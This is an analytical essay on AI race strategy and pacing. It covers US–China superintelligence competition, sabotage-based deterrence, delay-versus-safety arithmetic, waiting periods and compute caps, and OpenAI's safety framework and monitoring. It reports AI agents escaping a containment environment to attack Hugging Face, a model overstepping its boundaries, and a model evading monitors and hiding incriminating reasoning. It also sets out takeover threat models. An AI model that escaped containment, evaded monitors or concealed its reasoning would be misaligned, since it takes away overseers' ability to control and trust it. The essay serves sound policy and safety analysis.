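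A country could race without much risk of attack if its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing for it and the country would have no reason to hurry. It could try to keep its project secret, but rivals can watch construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little by racing, while security good enough to keep spies out gives the rival more reason to use force.

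Rendall and colleagues also count war among the main dangers of a race, but they give reasons to doubt that a government would attack first. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and sabotage might not end a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless computing. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

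These doubts point to a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, which treats governments as either aware of the stakes or not. A government that sees a 30% chance that superintelligence will be decisive has good reason to fund its own programme, but much less reason to bomb a nuclear power. A rival can therefore be worried enough to race but not to attack. This is the best reply for supporters of racing, but it is most convincing early on, because as the leader gets closer to superintelligence, its rival becomes more certain of the danger and has less time to act.

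A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Faster military AI leaves commanders less time to decide, which could tempt governments to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both believe they would win a war. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

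*Against racing to AGI* adds that a country may put its forces on hair-trigger alert merely because it believes a rival's AI can find its submarines. This danger remains even if, as Fearon argues, a successful first strike is nearly impossible, because a mistaken belief is enough to cause it.

### Losing control of a winning system

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control of superintelligence both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. To provide a decisive advantage, the system would also have to outclass the AI that rivals had by then, which probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Engineers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked.

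Supporters of racing often reply that slowing down would do little for safety. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and they increasingly use them as assistants, so a slowdown in AI would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true but argue that much safety research is useful only if the developer can stop.

The argument uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe while the capability of its systems stays below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can warn the developer that it is about to exceed that level, but the warning achieves nothing if the developer carries on. A country whose overriding aim is to come first has given up much of its ability to act on such warnings.

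If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have only half as long to use each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. A racing country could compensate by devoting twice as many chips and people to safety, but it would have to take them from the work that keeps it ahead.

Alignment research would not remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

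- A misaligned system takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient system to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over power to AI systems bit by bit.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five risks has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 23%, and a perfect solution to misalignment would lower it only to about 19%. The other four depend heavily on laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to change however good the models are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a trustworthy superintelligence might help with these too, for example by working out agreements that both sides could accept. But that help would arrive only after the race, too late to prevent the war they fear.

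### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman also warn of an American dictator, the danger that Rendall and colleagues raised against Aschenbrenner. They argue that this danger follows from the assumption of a decisive advantage, because the advantage would belong to the few people in charge of the system, whether in a company, a government project or the security services.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a safe system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Choosing those principles is partly a political task, and a hurried, secret project excludes the public from it. Better technical control does not help, because a system that obeys its operators more reliably is more dangerous if they misuse it.

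China's weaker checks on power are a good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but they do not show that an American victory is better than neither country building such a system.

Three American companies are closely matched, so no single group has a monopoly. Their rivalry provides only limited protection, because if the first superintelligence is decisive, its owner could overpower the other two companies as well. A single national project of the kind the USCC recommended would remove even that protection.

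### Races that nobody wins

A country that races can also lose. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would not be guaranteed to finish first. If China is not yet racing for superintelligence, an American sprint could persuade it to start, and the United States would have given up a comfortable lead in a slower contest for a faster one whose outcome is uncertain. An American hawk would answer that holding back offers no guarantee either, since China could start racing for its own reasons, and the United States would then be further ahead if it had already sped up.

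More racers would also mean more chances for a fatal mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. This is sometimes called the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them went ahead.

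Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI experts, has argued that the AI itself could win such a race. She distinguishes what people are doing from what is good for them. Chess champions may be playing as hard as they can, but their effort is a mistake if the prizes are for draughts. Companies and governments can likewise be racing to build AI even though winning would not benefit them.

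In 2026 Grace compared AI to the Trojan horse. In this analogy, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid of what the others will gain from theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. It is not wise for a city to pull in a bigger horse just because its neighbour is pulling one in.

The comparison works less well for a city that abstains alone, because the soldiers in the legend sacked only the city that let them in, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would threaten every country. Abstaining therefore protects a country only if the others abstain too. Someone who favours racing could add that if some city is certain to bring a horse in, it should be the most careful one, because that city is most likely to search the horse beforehand. This is a fair reply if the careful city would take the time to search, which is difficult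 if it has to bring its horse in before the others do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Rival superpowers would each threaten to sabotage any project that endangered their survival, and if they took each other's threats seriously, none would start one. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

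A government would start with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres would be the last resort. To keep the conflict under control, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

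One difficulty is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. A satellite can find a large data centre, but from above, one that serves customers looks much like one used to automate AI research. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would have to steal equivalent evidence.

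The proposed limits that a rival must not cross are also unclear and impossible to monitor, according to *Refining MAIM* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which doubts that sabotage could prevent progress. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. A training run might fail because of sabotage or an ordinary fault, and a government that guessed wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

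It is also unclear whether a government could carry out its threat of sabotage. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack. The threat might therefore encourage a country to sprint in secret, which is the behaviour it is meant to deter.

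Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, but they worry that if AI helps companies protect themselves from hackers and saboteurs, attackers will be left with only missiles. For now, attackers still seem to have milder options, judging by how easily GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network, although a national AI project would probably be much better defended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the giant data centres that make good targets.

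In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make this impulse stabilising. Declared steps of escalation would make the limits clearer, and more openness about data centres would make violations easier to see. These are reasonable answers to the problems of detection and red lines, but they require rivals to share information and agree on rules, and governments that could do that would already be some way towards a treaty.

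The best defence of the deterrence proposal against worries about escalation is that an open race also raises the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which is more dangerous. Deterrence would at least slow AI development and leave more time for safety work. That makes it worth considering in an emergency, but its supporters have not shown that it would be stable for long.

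In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that it can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. A country that can withstand an attack has less reason to fear a rival's lead and gives that rival less reason to strike. This strategy conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because systems designed to survive an attack are difficult to sabotage.

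### Slow progress, gradual advantage and determined rivals

The case against racing is aimed at people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage soon. If superintelligence is decades away, the arguments on both sides are weaker, because there is little danger of a preventive war over it now and little to gain from hurrying. The experts in Grace's 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that forecast timelines have become much shorter since then.

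The argument changes more if the advantage is gradual. Katzke and Futerman think a lead that grows slowly is unlikely to become decisive, because rivals would see it coming and new methods spread across borders. If the lead isn't decisive, rivals have less reason to attack, and the people who control the best system have less power over everyone else. There is also less to win, but a country might still want the bargaining power that comes from being somewhat ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* does not refute the case for that more modest aim, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

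Loss of control could remain a danger even if neither country can achieve dominance. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation without being reliable enough to give either country an advantage. Racing could then leave both countries worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War, with more powerful weapons and a risk that proxy wars would spread.

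The hardest case for the critics is a rival that will not stop. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that regards those two outcomes as equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

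Small changes to the example reverse the decision. If the United States could get the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, by agreement or otherwise, it would do better to hold back, even though it could not be sure that China would do the same. The decision also changes if the government thinks extinction is worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose that it is k times as bad, that loss of control would mean extinction, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Building is better only if

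0.10k < 0.02k + 0.18

which means that k must be below 2.25. A government that considered extinction three times as bad as Chinese dominance should hold back.

But if China is certain to build superintelligence, then by the same arithmetic the United States does better to build it first, however bad extinction is. The chance of extinction is 10% either way, and holding back adds a 90% chance of Chinese dominance. This assumes that an American success would stop the Chinese project, and that hurrying would not make the American system less safe. If both projects went ahead, there would be two chances to lose control instead of one.

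Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, because no government is certain to race and each is more likely to race if it sees the other racing. Their argument therefore depends on China responding to US actions. That is plausible, but the public evidence about China's intentions is too limited to settle it. A supporter of racing who has good reason to believe that China is already committed can reasonably reject their conclusion.

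### Declining to race without stopping

None of these critics recommends that one country stop while its rivals carry on. *Against racing to AGI* defines a racing country as one whose main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI first, and which therefore avoids any rule that might slow it down. A country that rejects this aim can still build advanced AI. It can require safety tests before each new step, protect its models from theft, make its infrastructure more resilient and propose limits that would apply to both itself and its rivals. If it later found strong evidence that a rival was rushing to reach AGI, it could speed up, although it would have lost some time.

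This answers the common argument that anyone who opposes racing would surrender to China. A country that stopped alone could leave the future to a less careful rival. Slowing down somewhat would give up part of its lead, and whether that is too much depends on how large the lead is and what the country does with the extra time.

Some safety work is also useful without an agreement between rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that learns how to align advanced AI has the same reason to tell its rivals, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. The comparison is imperfect because a technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions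 better also makes it more useful, including for military purposes, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

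## What delay costs and what extra time buys

Building AI more slowly leaves more time to make each system safe, but it also postpones whatever good the system would do, and in the meantime people die of diseases it might have cured. Whether a month of delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the system and how much good it postpones.

### Treatments and growth that arrive later

Amodei wants to slow down, but he knows from his own life how delay can harm people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth.

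The economic growth lost to a delay would also add up. If AI doubled the world's annual growth from 3% to 6%, a one-year delay would leave income almost 3% lower in every later year. A rich household would hardly notice the difference, but a town in a poor country could go without a clinic because of it.

If progress at the frontier slows, hospitals and laboratories can keep finding uses for existing models, so we lose only the extra good that better models would have done. Slow clinical trials do not reduce this loss much, because a drug that needs eight years of trials still reaches patients a year later if it is discovered a year later.

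The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the danger of losing control of superintelligence, now argues in detail that long delays are harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most illnesses.

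Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

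which means that x can be as high as 97%.

That figure is so high because it assumes 1,400 years of life. If success gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

All these percentages compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Most people who want to slow down do not want to wait for ever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Decisions about pacing depend on the value of waiting one more year.

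### The price of one year

If AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.7% of the world's 8.2 billion people. This is an upper bound on the lives lost to a year's delay. If only existing lives count, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about 0.7 percentage points.

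Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, and only existing lives count | 0.7 percentage points |
| The same, but a 20% risk of disaster remains after the delay | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| AI gives each person 10 more years, and years of life count instead of lives | 0.15 points |
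| AI prevents every death, but 100 future people also count for each person alive | 0.007 points |

The second figure is lower because some of the people an earlier launch would have saved would instead have died in the disaster.

Waiting can also add risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect people from other existential threats, such as synthetic biology, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer. If a year's delay added 0.5 points of such risk, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 1.2 points instead of 0.7 to break even.

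Whether a 0.7-point reduction in risk is a lot to ask of a year's delay depends on how high the risk is to begin with. The extra year has to remove about a twentieth of the risk if it is 15%, as Roussel and colleagues assumed for a state that races, but nearly three quarters if it is 1%. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk below 0.7% should oppose a year's delay however well people would use the time.

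### How long to wait

Bostrom also models the choice of launch date, assuming that safety research steadily lowers the risk. It is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the risk starts low, and to wait a few years if it starts high. The best wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if the research achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting.

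This model overstates the harm of a short delay. It represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat less if a large risk remains. That is more than three times the 0.7 points in the calculation above. The error matters less over several decades, because the people alive today grow old and their death rate rises.

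Bostrom shows that the best date also depends on people's preferences. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because extra centuries of life are worth less to them. But they should wait less than others if life after superintelligence would be so much better that waiting is a hardship. Risk aversion also favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from speed than young people with comfortable lives, so no single date is best for everybody.

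In many situations, he advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help.

This leaves the pause until it is hardest to keep, because the leader would have to hold back a finished system while its rivals caught up. Bostrom's model has one decision-maker and no rivals, although he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The model also assumes the danger comes at launch, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

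In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left out other important factors, including the interests of future generations. Counting them could reverse his conclusions. If each living person is matched by 100 future people, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls to a hundredth of the figure in the table above.

### What the time is for

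These calculations all assume that waiting makes AI safer, which depends on what people do in the meantime. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It proposed that they use the time to develop shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. Thousands of people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause.

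Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can do all these things, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

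He is probably right about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked for rules and outside checks, and people can start drawing those up without a deceptive model to study. AI companies began giving outside evaluators employee-like access only in the autumn of 2026, so an earlier start might have helped. His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point they have to stop waiting for better models to study, and when depends on how fast capability is growing.

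### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best public evidence about that is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The team relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

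Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI also finds acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Faster progress alone does not prove that AI is building AI, because a better kind of model can speed up progress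 even if people do all the research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI is responsible for doubling overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers' labour about 10 times. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

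Cotra had no part in METR's study, and she considers the figure of 10 very uncertain. But if it is roughly right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the rate of progress. Limiting computing power would then be an effective way to slow progress, and chips are easier to audit than ideas.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

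Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell what share of AI assistance goes into safety research. If the share is large, a month of delay allows much more safety work now than it would have in 2023.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, because researchers have to work with older models. Amodei's proposed legislation would include an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, and would let a government agency extend the wait.

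In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose a longer wait. Companies would use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Besides slowing progress, this would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Developers could use the time to look for signs of misalignment.

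The rule's effect depends a lot on which models and whose research it covers. If it applied only to large improvements, a company could make a series of small ones and use each immediately. If it covered only a company's own research, rivals could buy access to the new model and use it for their research.

### Caps on computing power

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate this with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. Moving computing power away from capabilities reduces that share to 19%, and raises the share for customers to 51% and for other research to 11%. Customers would therefore get more use out of existing models, which would offset part of the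 loss from delay.

The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. Sorting is the hard part because much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capabilities research, but they admit that many cases are borderline.

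Lifland and colleagues propose addressing this by restricting how a company uses its computing power. It might have to spend at least 70% on serving customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions, leaving at most 5% for private research. The company could still slip capabilities research into the published share, but it would gain little because its rivals could read the results.

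### Safety tests that control the pace

Another approach lets a company take the next step only after it shows that the risk is below a limit. This slows development only when safety has not kept up, and it rewards companies for making their systems safer. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run version ideal. Their example limit is 1% existential risk per month, but a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of more than 11%.

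The main problem is measuring the risk. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher than the company reported. In Bostrom's model of safety tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so passing a test may prove little. Even such crude tests are useful, because the developer can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

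Amodei favours blocking models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers limits on computing power for now, because he considers the science of risk assessment too immature to avoid contested judgements. He still thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models.

### Delayed training runs

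A company can also start training later. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the start moved from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

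Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, before using that model for research on improving later ones.

Outsiders could confirm that a company had delayed a release, but it would be much harder to confirm that it had slowed its internal research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing needs audited reports of how a company uses its chips. Otherwise, a company could follow the rules on the chips that auditors see and break them on others.

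### How much time each measure gains

The AI Futures Project has estimated these effects by simulating how better AI speeds up AI research. Its median estimates are as follows.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
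| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The waiting periods delay the first milestone by roughly their own length. They delay the second by more, probably because each generation of AI helps build the next, so the effects of several waits add up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) similarly expect waiting periods to help more in the long term, while a compute cap would slow progress immediately, so they would ideally combine the two.

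Anthropic's training delay has such a small effect in the simulation because the rest of its research continues. The company can keep running experiments and use what it learns when it starts the training run. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, but he still expects the training delay to matter less than a 14-day wait that a company kept up throughout the period of rapid progress.

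Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers and its lead even if dangerous AI arrives only a few days later. The delay could also achieve its stated purpose without slowing AI much, because Anthropic gets six more weeks to build defences before there are new weights to steal.

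All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are the midpoints of wide ranges. For the 60–90 day wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Larsen and Dean describe their estimate for the cap as rough. Cotra says that METR's findings, taken at face value, point to faster progress than *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario, had projected.

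The upper-bound calculation assumes that AI would end all deaths once it could automate nearly all white-collar work. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would then lead to about 18 to 25 million more deaths. In expectation, it would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near 15%, but achieving it depends on companies using the time well.

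### Rivals and spare chips

The most common objection is that rivals catch up while the careful developer waits. Even if the American companies slow down together, their joint lead over China limits how long they can wait. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei is more hopeful about what a year or two could achieve. They disagree mainly about how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which is also the assumption that most affects Bostrom's waiting times.

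A slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models, and Lifland and colleagues add that any methods those companies stole would be less advanced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months because, as AI takes over more research and other work, more chips mean more researchers, experiments and workers.

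Suppose the United States limited capabilities research to 15% of its computing power while China devoted 64%, the starting share in Larsen and Dean's example. The United States would still have about twice as much computing power for this research as China. But if three American companies shared it equally while China pooled its chips in one project, each company would have only about 70% as much as China. Parrack considers this possibility among the objections, along with the risk that export controls fail and China acquires more chips.

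Slowing down could also lead to a more sudden jump in capabilities later, which McAleese lists as a factor that could increase the risk. If developers stopped training new models for two years while their stock of chips doubled every year, they would restart with four times as many. They could then skip straight to a much larger model, without the intermediate ones that would have given researchers some warning. This problem, known as a hardware overhang, would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the halt because they had less use for them.

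Waiting periods create little overhang, since companies keep training new models and only have to leave the latest ones out of their research. A cap creates more. If a government lifted a 15% cap overnight and companies returned to 64%, the computing power they use for capabilities research would rise about fourfold. Raising the cap gradually would give researchers time to study each new generation, but companies would have to accept the limit even though they had enough chips to go much faster.

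## Control inside AI companies, and how it holds under competition

No law yet imposes a waiting period or a cap on computing power, so control over the most capable models depends mainly on rules that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had one.

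The frameworks follow a similar procedure. A company identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets a threshold for each and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and monitors the model, and somebody decides whether training or release may go ahead. Each step takes time or money that a rival might not spend.

### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

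OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

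A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that the results reflect what the model can do. Experts can then investigate further.

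GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. For such a model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had already stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and the company released the model two days later.

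A complete halt might have been counterproductive, since engineers need a model to test its safeguards. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI had not worked out in advance what a Critical model would require. It wrote the standard while it was preparing to launch the product, then judged for itself whether it had met it. OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

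The new safeguards made a measurable difference. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, these were OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders later found Astra overstepping its boundaries in other tests.

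Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into AISI's test network, but it is long enough to copy many files.

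This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. A rival that skipped it could run about a fifth more work on the same chips. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored only the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous.

Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. Releasing a model on that basis means relying more on alignment tests, which the model might recognise as tests.

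OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, but the leadership can reject them or decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that the framework does not bind the company to any safety practice. The chief executive's power to accept any remaining risk supports their view, although the framework evidently did influence OpenAI's actions in August.

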